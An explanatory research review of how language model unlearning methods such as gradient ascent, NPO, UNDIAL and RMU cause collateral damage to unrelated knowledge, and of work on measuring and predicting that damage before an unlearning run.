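# Predicting collateral damage from language model unlearning before it is run

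## Unlearning, its side effects, and the need for an early warning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Developers want it for private data, copyrighted books and hazardous material such as weapons protocols. It is done through further training, which seldom affects only the targeted knowledge. A model that has unlearned how to make a bomb may also give worse answers about fertiliser or cooking. Researchers call this unintended loss of knowledge collateral damage. Developers usually find it, if at all, by testing the model after unlearning. There is a small, recent literature on whether they could estimate it beforehand.

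So far, researchers have only partly predicted collateral damage, and only on small models. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Su and colleagues unlearned many topics from two open models of seven and eight billion parameters, using three unlearning methods, and then fitted a predictor to features of the texts. The predictor was clearly better than chance at ranking texts by how much damage unlearning would cause, but how well it worked varied between methods. They offer it as a screening tool and write that it does not replace final evaluation. Nobody has yet shown a predictor good enough to make testing after unlearning unnecessary. The study also did not test RMU, a prominent method that works on a model's internal activations.

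### How unlearning changes a model

Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. Data protection law in Europe and California gives people a right to have their data deleted. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the older remedies, cleaning the training data or training with formal privacy guarantees, require retraining the model for every deletion request. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and listed copyright and safety as motives alongside privacy. On safety, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without hazardous knowledge cannot reveal it even when a user gets past its refusals.

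An unlearning run uses two collections of text. The forget set contains the examples whose knowledge the model should lose. The retain set, in the textbook definition, is all the rest of the training data, and the ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Qiu and colleagues note that nobody can build this ideal model for comparison in the case of large language models, because the training data are too large and often proprietary. In practice, the retain set is a sample, such as a few hundred benchmark questions or some Wikipedia passages. The sample helps preserve the knowledge it covers, but most of what the model knows has no example in it.

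Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest method. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, which makes each next word of the training text more probable. In the first paper on the subject, Jang and colleagues reversed the sign of the loss on the forget set, so that each step makes those words less probable. On GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, they reported little or no harm across nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. They also found that forgetting many examples at once did substantial harm, and that difficulty depended heavily on the kind of text, such as code, licences or Wikipedia, which suggests that the choice of forget set matters.

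In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) traced a flaw in GA to the loss it increases, which has no upper bound. They showed in a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of roughly constant size, so every further step keeps moving the weights. They call the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which general ability quickly drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish.

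The usual fix is to add a retain term to the GA objective, computed on the retain set. This term can be the ordinary training loss or a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the new model's outputs and the original's. Training then raises the loss on the forget set while the retain term limits damage on the retain set. The term protects other knowledge only to the extent that this knowledge changes together with the retain examples.

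Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, changes the forget side. It borrows from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

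where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the forget answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability for it, and $\beta$ is a setting. Differentiating gives the GA gradient multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The weight starts at 1, when the two models agree, and sinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so forgotten examples stop pushing. As $\beta$ goes to 0 the method turns back into plain GA.

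Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, found that NPO slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. On the MUSE benchmark, the model collapsed under both GA and NPO when training continued. Their own method, UNDIAL, stabilizes because it trains the model towards fixed target probabilities. At each position in a forget text, they compute the target by taking the original model's scores over the vocabulary, subtracting a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the score of the true next token, and converting the result into probabilities.

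RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on a model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that pass between its layers. It pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a random direction on forget texts, and penalises any drift from their original values on retain texts. Li and colleagues first described the approach as CUT, with a steering vector that pointed from "expert" towards "novice" instead of the random direction. They updated the weights of only three layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU's push as feature-agnostic, meaning that it ignores which features the activations encode. If harmless knowledge shares those activations, it would presumably be affected too.

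### Damage that benchmarks miss

The overall scores in early unlearning papers hide some of the damage. Li and colleagues used CUT to reduce the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores on its virology and computer security sections fell steeply, while those on college biology and college computer science held steady. Li and colleagues attributed this to the use of general Wikipedia text as the retain set, which gave the method no way to distinguish introductory virology from hazardous virology.

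Dong and colleagues report an even starker contrast. At one strength of GA on the smallest GPT-Neo model, average accuracy over six question-answering benchmarks fell only from 0.503 to 0.489. MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.718 to 0.119. Accuracy on several of the benchmarks was close to guessing level before unlearning, so it had little room to fall.

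Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, set out to find such losses systematically. They define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

1. The question is valid and well formed.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The condition on the forget set keeps successful removals from counting as damage, and the requirement that questions be valid keeps a search from counting nonsense questions as holes. The definition doesn't limit how far a hole can be from the forgotten material. A later study of models that handle both images and text, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), formally defines holes to include only harmless inputs whose representations lie close to the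 forget set. Ko and colleagues' definition is safer for predicting damage because it doesn't assume that damage stays close.

Ko and colleagues tested four methods on models of seven billion parameters. They used three of them to remove 50 harmful examples about drugs, weapons and banned substances from Mistral-7B-Instruct: GA with a KL retain term, NPO with a retain loss, and LLMU, a GA variant that also trains the model to give mismatched answers to harmful prompts. The retain set was the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. They trained each model until a separate classifier found no harmful answers. For the fourth method, RMU, they used the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, with biology papers as the forget set.

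Ko and colleagues then used two kinds of question. For the *adjacent* questions, a language model picked keywords from each harmful example in the forget set (four for the drugs-and-weapons set, five for the biology papers) and wrote one harmless question about each keyword. For example, a text on pipe bombs led to a question about pipes in plumbing and another about potassium nitrate in farming. No unlearned model was used to write these questions. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help to answer. This left 161 questions for the three gradient-based methods and 105 of the original 1,000 for RMU. Ko and colleagues suspect that most of the RMU questions were removed because the biology papers contain so much ordinary science that they overlap with most harmless biology questions.

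*Latent* questions come from a search against the unlearned model. Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another language model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. In each round, the generator turns a seed prompt into a question, the unlearned model answers, and a judge model grades the exchange. An invalid question scores 0, a valid question with a gibberish answer scores 10, and valid questions with better answers score less. Extra rewards for variety keep the generator from repeating one successful question. Ko and colleagues collected every question that scored 10, filtered them as before, and removed near-duplicates. This left 75 latent questions for RMU and 300 or 350 for each of the other methods.

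For the final measurement, a judge model rated answers from the original and unlearned models from 1 to 10, where 1 typically means an incomplete or nonsensical reply. The table shows Ko and colleagues' results.

| Method | Adjacent: mean score, before → after | Adjacent: share scored 1 after | Latent: mean score, before → after | Latent: share scored 1 after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
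| RMU | 7.848 → 4.495 | 45.7% | 7.747 → 1.040 | 98.7% | 0.585 → 0.574 |
| GA with KL term | 7.261 → 2.255 | 75.2% | 6.103 → 1.126 | 89.4% | 0.535 → 0.516 |
| LLMU | 7.261 → 3.453 | 38.5% | 5.883 → 1.129 | 89.4% | 0.535 → 0.512 |
| NPO with retain loss | 7.261 → 3.658 | 31.7% | 6.217 → 1.187 | 82.3% | 0.535 → 0.536 |

These scores reflect obvious failures. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GA model just repeated the word "here". The RMU model produced incoherent text when asked how virology relates to other sciences.

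### What the 98.7% means

The 98.7% in the RMU row is the number people quote, and it is easy to misread. It is not a failure rate over ordinary questions. The generator earned its reward by making the model fail, and Ko and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had already failed as badly as the scale allows. Scoring the survivors again was bound to give a figure near 100%. What the experiment does establish is that such questions exist, that a search can find them by the dozen, and that the original model could answer them. (The original did so rather well for the RMU questions and only middlingly for the others, with averages around 6. The filters check that a question is valid and lies outside the forget set; they do not check that the original answered it well.)

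One of their side experiments shows the effect of selection. They ran the search on LLMU at earlier stages of training. After 600 steps the unlearning was nearly complete, with 4% of answers still harmful, and the model looked almost intact, scoring 7.012 on adjacent questions against 7.261 originally. The search still found latent questions on which the model averaged 1.270. By step 740, when the last harmful answers had gone, the adjacent score had dropped to 3.447. The latent score barely differed between the lightly and the heavily damaged model, so the adjacent score is plainly the more useful measure of how much damage there is.

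The adjacent shares, 45.7% for RMU and 75.2% for GA with the KL term, are the figures to take seriously as rates, because Ko and colleagues chose those questions without using the unlearned model. However, they cover only keyword questions close to dangerous material, and a typical user asks few of those.

The RMU result needs another caution because its latent questions were not remote from the target topic. When Ko and colleagues sorted them, nearly all were about viruses, vaccines and diagnostics, while those for the gradient-based methods ranged over food, folklore, law and entertainment. The RMU filter also seems to have compared questions with only 200 samples from the biology corpus. Li and colleagues' released model presumably trained on more of it, so some questions may have touched material that the model was supposed to forget. A developer removing pathogen knowledge might accept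 a weaker answer on vaccine history, but incoherent text is harder to defend.

The benchmarks missed almost all of this damage for RMU. Besides the MMLU figures in the table, ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, went from 0.813 to 0.812, and MT-Bench, which rates open-ended conversation, went from 7.26 to 6.96. For GA with the KL term, the evidence that they missed it is weaker than the paper suggests. MT-Bench fell from 6.70 to 5.49 and ARC-easy from 0.799 to 0.725, which an attentive developer would have noticed. Part of the gap between benchmark scores and actual damage comes from format, since a model may still pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test when it can no longer write a sentence on the subject. Format cannot explain all of the gap, because the RMU model did nearly as well as before on MT-Bench, where it had to write.

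Ko and colleagues repeated the LLMU experiment with three random seeds and had three different judge models grade the answers. This time they updated all the model's weights, whereas the main runs had trained only a small set of added ones. The damage appeared under every judge. With GPT-4o mini judging, the mean adjacent score fell from 7.33 to 5.24 on a ten-point scale, and the standard deviation rose from 0.12 to 2.05. Evidently, the same forget set, method and settings can do very different amounts of harm from one run to the next. An estimate based on the forget set, the retain set and the original model therefore cannot account for any effect of the random seed.

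### From searching to predicting

The search takes a lot of compute because it needs a finished unlearned model, a second model of seven billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning to question it, and calls to a judge throughout. Ko and colleagues list the tuning of this search among their limitations, although in their own checks the latent score stayed between 1.10 and 1.20 across twelve variations of the settings. Having to repeat the search is a bigger burden, because the holes depend on the method, the data and the settings. A developer who changes the learning rate or swaps the forget set has a different model and must search again.

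The search also finds holes too late, after the developer has run the unlearning and damaged the model. Patching the holes afterwards either brought harmful answers back or left new holes to find. Developers can write adjacent questions earlier, as soon as the forget set exists, but they can't score them until there is an unlearned model to answer them.

Ko and colleagues ask for future work to "predict which benign knowledge is at risk when specific data are forgotten", and to build protection into the training from the start. The following year, Su and colleagues defined the prediction task as estimating, before any unlearning takes place, how much performance the model will lose on another set of texts when it unlearns a given forget set. They did not let their predictor use the model's gradients, although the problem does not require this restriction.

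The general question is whether a developer can predict which harmless knowledge a planned unlearning run will damage, and how badly. The developer may use only the forget set, the retain set, and the original model, including its outputs, activations and gradients. Trial unlearning runs on that forget set are not allowed, and neither are test questions that a search has optimized to make a model fail.

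## Deciding what to predict and from which inputs

To predict collateral damage, researchers first have to define it as a number. They differ on what the number describes, which model they compare the unlearned model with, and how they measure the difference. The same run can look fairly selective under one definition and indiscriminate under another, so a claim to predict damage means little without a stated definition.

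### Forget sets, pairs and single examples

The coarsest prediction is a single damage score for each forget set. A developer can use it to rank candidate forget sets by risk, which helps when there is some freedom in choosing the examples. But the score is an average over texts chosen to represent everything else the model knows, so a developer who sees a bad score still doesn't know which knowledge needs protecting.

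Su and colleagues instead work with pairs of a forget set and an evaluation set, which is the text on which they measure the damage. A hospital, for example, could ask about damage to clinical text in particular. Averaging the scores over many evaluation sets gives an overall score for the forget set, but the scores for individual pairs can't be recovered from that average.

The smallest unit to make predictions about is a single example. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) scores each example in the forget set by how strongly it resists removal. Resistance differs from damage, though the two may well be correlated. It is also unclear whether scores for single examples can be combined into a prediction for the whole forget set, since Jang and colleagues found that forgetting many examples at once did substantial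 harm.

All of these units cover harmless questions asked on their own. *RA²* (2026) uses a measure called forget-adjacent utility, which places a question about hazardous knowledge before an ordinary MMLU question and scores only the answer to the MMLU question. An unlearned model may answer the MMLU question correctly on its own but fail when it follows the hazardous one, and a prediction made for the MMLU question alone would miss that loss.

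### Which model to compare with

The textbook way to measure damage is to compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget data. This counts only the losses that a perfect removal would not also have caused, whereas a comparison with the original model counts every loss. The two measures probably differ most close to the forget set. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can sometimes rebuild a removed capability from fragments of harmless knowledge, so a truly clean removal would have to remove those fragments too. A comparison with the original model would count their loss as damage.

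Retraining a reference model is practical when researchers added the knowledge themselves. TOFU, a standard benchmark, contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and then make it unlearn some of them. The reference is a second copy, fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept. Unlearning succeeds if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models, which in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) means a p-value above 0.05. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses a similar comparison to evaluate the metrics, counting a metric as faithful if it separates models that learned the target facts from models that never did.

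For pretrained knowledge in a large model there is no such copy, and both Su and colleagues and Ko and colleagues compare with the original. That is also the more natural choice for an early warning. The original model is the only one a developer has at that stage, and users will judge the new model by what the old one could do. (Some theoretical work on unlearning does use the retrained reference, which makes its results harder to carry over.)

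### Perplexity before and after

The cheapest measure is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it faced ten equally likely ones. Su and colleagues divide the perplexity on a passage $x$ after unlearning by the perplexity before:

$$R(x) = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{after}}(x)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{before}}(x)}.$$

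A perplexity ratio of 1 means no change. The measure works on any text and needs no questions and no judge model.

They used it to map how damage spreads. They chose WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because both models they tested had probably seen Wikipedia in pretraining; low perplexity on sample passages supported this guess. They turned each passage into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and grouped the vectors into ten topical clusters, discarding passages that fitted none. From each cluster they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, each with 50 further passages as a retain set, for a total of 100 forget sets. They unlearned each forget set from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GA, NPO and UNDIAL with the same training settings, and measured each resulting model on texts from all ten clusters.

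In all six combinations of model and method, the average ratio was highest on the forget set, lower on other passages from the same cluster, and lowest on the other clusters, where some damage remained. For GA on Llama, the three averages were 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42. The ratios varied widely by method. GA on Qwen reached 12.85 on the forget set, while NPO and UNDIAL stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 on both models. Su and colleagues link the GA figures to its lack of a retain term. Few developers would run GA without one today, so the GA figures show the pattern clearly but probably overstate the damage a careful developer would see.

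Passages also varied widely around these averages. Some, mostly those far from the forget set, ended at or slightly below 1, while under GA many others had very large increases. Su and colleagues broke down the NPO and UNDIAL results for Llama by topic and found that forgetting some topics did wider damage than forgetting others, and that some topics were more easily damaged whatever the model forgot. A single score per forget set would miss the second effect, which is a good argument for working with pairs.

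Su and colleagues report 2.15 for two different quantities for GA on Llama, and the second needs checking. The first is the spread across the three kinds of text, where the arithmetic is right, since 5.20 divided by 2.42 is 2.15. The second is the ratio between the highest and lowest impact across the 100 forget sets, which they use to argue that forget sets are worth auditing. There is no reason for these two quantities to agree. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. The breakdown by topic still suggests that the choice of forget set matters, but it doesn't show how much.

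### Dividing by the amount forgotten

A harsh run damages everything more than a gentle one. To compare runs, Su and colleagues divide the damage on the evaluation set $e$ by the change on the forget set $f$, both on a log scale:

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}.$$

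Their trained predictor estimates this quantity, the collateral damage ratio. Because log perplexity is the average loss per token, the ratio is the rise in loss on the evaluation set divided by the rise in loss on the forget set. A value of 0 means no damage, 1 means loss rose equally on both sets, and anything above 1 means it rose more on the evaluation set.

The GA averages for Llama show the rough scale. The logs of these averages are about 1.65 on the forget set (from 5.20), 1.34 on the same topic (from 3.80) and 0.88 on other topics (from 2.42). The collateral damage ratios are therefore roughly 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. These ratios are only illustrative, because a ratio computed from averages differs from the average of the ratios for single pairs, and a few extreme passages can pull the averages up. Even so, a model that loses about half as much on unrelated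 topics as on its target has not forgotten very selectively.

Dividing damage by forgetting strength hides the absolute size of the damage. At a ratio of 0.54, the gentlest run in the study, which raises perplexity on the forget set by a factor of 1.05, would raise perplexity on the other texts by under 3%, too little to notice. The harshest run, which raises forget-set perplexity by a factor of 12.85, would raise perplexity on the other texts about fourfold, enough to ruin the model. Both runs would get the same score, even though the gentlest barely removed anything. The ratio is also unreliable when the forget loss hardly moves, because the denominator is then so small that a little noise can change the ratio substantially.

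The collateral damage ratio can also be misleading when training goes on too long. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, removed biology from small models that they had trained on Wikipedia. As a reference, they used the biology loss of a model trained without the biology articles. Once an unlearned model's biology loss exceeds that level, they argue, any further rise reflects a broken model rather than the removal of knowledge. The further rise still increases the ratio's denominator, so the ratio may stay flat or even improve when a run breaks the model.

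Wybitul and colleagues avoid the division. They try four to six settings of each method with five random seeds, stop a run shortly after it passes the filtered model's loss, and compare the damage on retained text at one fixed amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the forget loss. This comparison is fairer, and it measures what a developer needs to know, which is how much damage comes with forgetting *enough*. However, it takes many runs and a filtered model, which only people who pretrain their own models have. For a developer without one, the simplest remedy is to predict the two losses separately and report both next to the ratio.

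### Accuracy and written answers

Perplexity is a stand-in for whether the model can still answer questions, which is what people care about. Su and colleagues checked the link between the two in one setting, GA on Llama, by generating multiple-choice questions from the passages and putting them to the models they had already unlearned. The perplexity ratios they list beside the results differ slightly from the averages above. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their figures, show what the collateral damage ratio would be with perplexity and with accuracy.

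| Texts | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before → after | Drop in points | Damage ratio from perplexity | Damage ratio from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% → 52.1% | 9.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% → 54.3% | 3.6 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% → 56.2% | 2.9 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The order is the same under both measures, as Su and colleagues wanted to establish, but the sizes differ. By accuracy, GA looks about twice as selective on the same topic as it does by perplexity, and the gap between same-topic and distant damage shrinks to less than a point. In the first row, perplexity on the forget set rose fivefold, yet the model could still answer more than half of the questions about it. Much of the apparent forgetting in the perplexity ratio was evidently a change in the probability the model assigned to the exact wording. Su and colleagues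 do not generalise from one model and one method, and they list perplexity among the study's limitations.

A larger study supports the decline with distance using accuracy alone. Rinberg and colleagues took 584 topics from the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write five multiple-choice questions per article, about 353,000 in all. For a concept $c$, they define the knowledge-delta as

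$$\Delta_U(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c),$$

where $U$ is accuracy on questions about $c$, $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one. Averaging it over all concepts at a given distance from the forgotten topic, and repeating this for every distance, yields a curve in place of a single score. They drew such curves for eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU. Every method did most harm close to the target. Some recovered smoothly with distance, while two of them, one being GA with a retain term, left steep losses at every distance.

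Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. If a developer divides collateral damage by forgetting strength, and measures forgetting on the exact texts used for unlearning, the denominator may overstate how much of the topic the model has forgotten. The collateral damage would then look smaller than it is.

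Grading written answers with a judge model, as Ko and colleagues did, is the strictest measure and requires the most resources. Perplexity is good enough for ranking thousands of pairs, and it was the only measure practical for Su and colleagues at that scale. But a diagnostic that predicts perplexity well may not predict incoherent answers, so that would need a separate test.

### What each method really needs

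Papers use the word "predict" loosely. The easiest way to see what a method offers is to check how much unlearning it requires before it produces a prediction.

A developer can compute some quantities as soon as the forget set exists, without running unlearning. Examples are the distance between two sets of texts and comparisons of the original model's activations or gradients on them. Someone must already have run unlearning to establish that the quantity tracks damage, but the developer doesn't have to repeat that work for each new request.

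The predictor that Su and colleagues trained takes inputs available before unlearning, but training it required the measured damage from past runs on other forget sets. Each predictor is also specific to one model and one unlearning method. The 100 unlearned models for a single combination took up about 1.5 terabytes. That is reasonable for a company that handles deletion requests every week. For someone planning a single run, training a predictor would take far more work than doing the run and testing the result.

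In *RippleBench*, Rinberg and colleagues found nearly identical curves on different base models and concluded that the curve is a property of the method. If they are right, a developer could look up a method's curve on somebody else's model instead of measuring it on their own. The evidence is limited to one method on four models and another, RMU, on two, with a single forgotten subject. In the study by Su and colleagues, GA behaved quite differently on two models, with a perplexity ratio on the forget set of 5.20 for Llama and 12.85 for Qwen.

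The difficulty score of Cheng and colleagues requires unlearning runs to build its reference points, although they present it as available before unlearning. The last step uses only the original model. It compares the circuit behind an example, meaning the internal connections the model relies on to produce it, with one circuit typical of easy examples and one typical of hard ones. But to find out which examples are easy and which are hard, they search over subsets of the same forget set by unlearning them, and repeat the search with five random seeds. Perhaps a developer could reuse the reference circuits for a later forget set, which would make the method much closer to a forecast.

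Finally, some methods need the unlearned model itself. The search for latent questions by Ko and colleagues is one, and its authors never claimed otherwise. The confusing case is MNEME, by Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, whose subtitle promises to predict the side effects of unlearning. The method works in four steps:

1. They run the original and the unlearned model on about 200 million tokens of general text and record the activations of both at one middle layer.
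2. They train a cross-coder on these pairs. This is a network that describes each pair as a combination of a few features from a shared list of roughly 100,000, with a separate decoder for each model. The decoders show which features became weaker after unlearning.
3. A large language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of it.
4. A language model reduces each description to a subject label of one or two words.

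Kassem and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models of three to eight billion parameters, then compared the resulting labels with the MMLU subjects on which scores had dropped. They report accuracies of 96%, 98% and 92%, against 47% for random guessing, although the abstract of their conference paper gives "up to 95%". It is hard to tell from these figures how many false alarms there were. In a companion test on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, even random guesses had a precision of 100%, which would happen only if every subject on the list counted as damaged.

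MNEME predicts how a model that has already undergone unlearning will perform on a benchmark that nobody has run on it yet. A developer who doesn't know what to test could use it to decide where to look, without access to the forget set. But it cannot warn anyone of damage before unlearning is run, so its accuracy isn't comparable to that of methods that try to predict damage beforehand.

### Knowledge added by fine-tuning and knowledge from pretraining

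To check a diagnostic, researchers also need a test bed of unlearning runs with known damage. TOFU is a convenient choice because it comes with a retrained reference and facts that no model knew before. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust TOFU. The paper studies models that handle both images and text, but its argument applies more generally.

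Let $s_{\text{target}}$ be a model's score on the knowledge to be removed and $s_{\text{heldout}}$ its score on other knowledge. Forgetting succeeds when $s_{\text{target}}$ falls to a threshold $\tau$. Suppose first that the model learned the target knowledge in fine-tuning, and let $\theta_0$ be its weights before fine-tuning. Restoring $\theta_0$ removes the target knowledge and, measured relative to $\theta_0$, does no damage to other knowledge. A solution without collateral damage therefore exists, although an unlearning method may not find it.

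If the target knowledge came from pretraining, $\theta_0$ itself contains it, and the weights have to move somewhere new. Let $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$ be the drop required. Chew and colleagues make three assumptions about the region around $\theta_0$:

- The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance that the weights move.
- The model is close to its best on the other knowledge, so that no small step improves it faster than a rate $\varepsilon_0$.
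- Moving the weights a distance $d$ in *any* direction carries a penalty on the other knowledge of at least $\mu d^2/2$.

The first assumption means that the weights must move at least $\gamma/K$. Over a distance $d$, the other knowledge can gain at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ and must lose at least $\mu d^2/2$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is smaller than $\mu\gamma/2K$, the loss wins at every distance that is large enough for forgetting, and putting in the minimum distance gives

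$$s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_u) \;\geq\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} \;>\; 0,$$

where $\theta_u$ are the weights after unlearning. When $\varepsilon_0$ is close to zero, having to forget twice as much makes the minimum cost four times as large.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but the bound depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that moving the weights in any direction noticeably affects a given body of knowledge. A model with billions of weights presumably has many directions that barely affect it, and good unlearning methods try to find exactly those. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and describe the bound as conditional. The bound also gives no figure for a real model until somebody estimates $K$ and $\mu$.

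Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes fine-tuned knowledge without damaging what the model already knew, but it also removes everything else learned in that fine-tuning. In TOFU, the model learns about the authors to be kept and the authors to be forgotten in the same fine-tuning, so restoring the earlier weights would erase both. Unlearning in TOFU can therefore still damage what the model knows about the authors to be kept.

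Their experiment is more persuasive than the bound. They compared real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones that they had added by fine-tuning, and applied NPO with identical settings to two models. The invented knowledge collapsed within the first epoch, while the real knowledge faded much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others destroyed the model. These results show that fine-tuned knowledge is quicker to remove. They don't measure damage to other knowledge, but a method that needs more training to reach the same forgetting has more opportunity to cause it.

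It is safer to assume that a diagnostic that works on TOFU may not work on pretrained knowledge, and that the damage measured on TOFU is probably an underestimate. This affects Cheng and colleagues' difficulty score, which they tested on TOFU and a set of film recommendations. Su and colleagues used pretrained Wikipedia knowledge, but this meant they had no retrained model as a reference. Wybitul and colleagues used both pretrained knowledge and a reference model that never saw the biology articles, but their models have 254 million parameters, about one-thirtieth the size of the Llama model that Su and colleagues used.

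## Comparing the texts, by distance and by a trained predictor

The diagnostics that need the least compute compare the text of the forget set and the evaluation set without using the model. They rely on the assumption that unlearning does the most harm to whatever resembles its target. Su et al. and Rinberg et al. both found that, on average, damage does decline with distance from the target. But an average over hundreds of topics doesn't help a developer much in predicting the damage for one particular pair of sets.

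### The distance between two averages

The usual tool is a sentence encoder, a small network that gives passages with similar meanings similar embeddings. Su and colleagues used one called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces 384 numbers per passage and is small enough for a laptop. The check has three steps:

1. Embed every passage in both sets.
2. Average the vectors within each set. The average is the set's centroid.
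3. Compare the forget centroid $c_f$ with the evaluation centroid $c_e$, using cosine similarity and Euclidean distance:

$$\cos(c_f, c_e) = \frac{c_f \cdot c_e}{\lVert c_f\rVert\,\lVert c_e\rVert}, \qquad d(c_f, c_e) = \lVert c_f - c_e\rVert.$$

A cosine of 1 means that the centroids point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

In this invented example, each passage has three numbers instead of 384. The forget set has two passages, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their centroid is (0.7, 0.7, 0), which has a length of 0.99. The table compares this centroid with three evaluation sets.

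| Evaluation set | Passages | Centroid | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0, 0.6), (0, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.22 | 1.21 |
| C | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, −1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0) | 1.00 | 0.64 |

For set A, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.63. Dividing by the two lengths, 0.99 and 0.71, gives a cosine of 0.90. The centroids differ by 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, so the distance is the square root of 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.47. Set A is riskier than set B on both measures.

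Set C is the awkward one. Two of its passages have a cosine of 0.71 with the forget centroid and the other two have a cosine of 0, yet the set as a whole scores a perfect 1.00, because the two unrelated passages cancel out in the average. Euclidean distance is harder to fool. Scattered passages produce a short centroid, so C ends up further away than A. (If all centroids had the same length, the two measures would always rank sets identically.)

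Real evaluation sets can hide risk in the same way. A thousand mixed passages may include a dozen that nearly duplicate the forget set, and these would barely move the centroid. It is worth also comparing each passage with the forget set, which needs no further embedding, and reading the closest few.

A developer also can't tell from the distance alone whether 0.47 means ruined performance on an evaluation set or a slight rise in loss, and the answer surely depends on the unlearning method. To forecast damage from distances, someone has to measure the damage from past runs and fit a predictor to it.

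### Training a predictor on past runs

Su and colleagues call their predictor an auditor. For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, they compute 80 features from the texts. Some describe the forget set alone, such as the length of its passages and how similar they are to each other, and others describe the evaluation set in the same way. The rest compare the two sets, and include both centroid measures and ratios of length and vocabulary. None of the features comes from the language model, so the auditors for Llama and Qwen receive identical inputs for the same pair. Any difference between their predictions must come from the damage measurements they were trained on.

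Training means choosing a function $g$ that minimises the squared error

$$\sum_{(f,e)} \left(g(\phi(f,e)) - \rho_{f,e}\right)^2,$$

where $\phi(f,e)$ is the list of features and $\rho_{f,e}$ is the measured collateral damage ratio. Because of the squaring, one error of 0.2 counts as much as four errors of 0.1.

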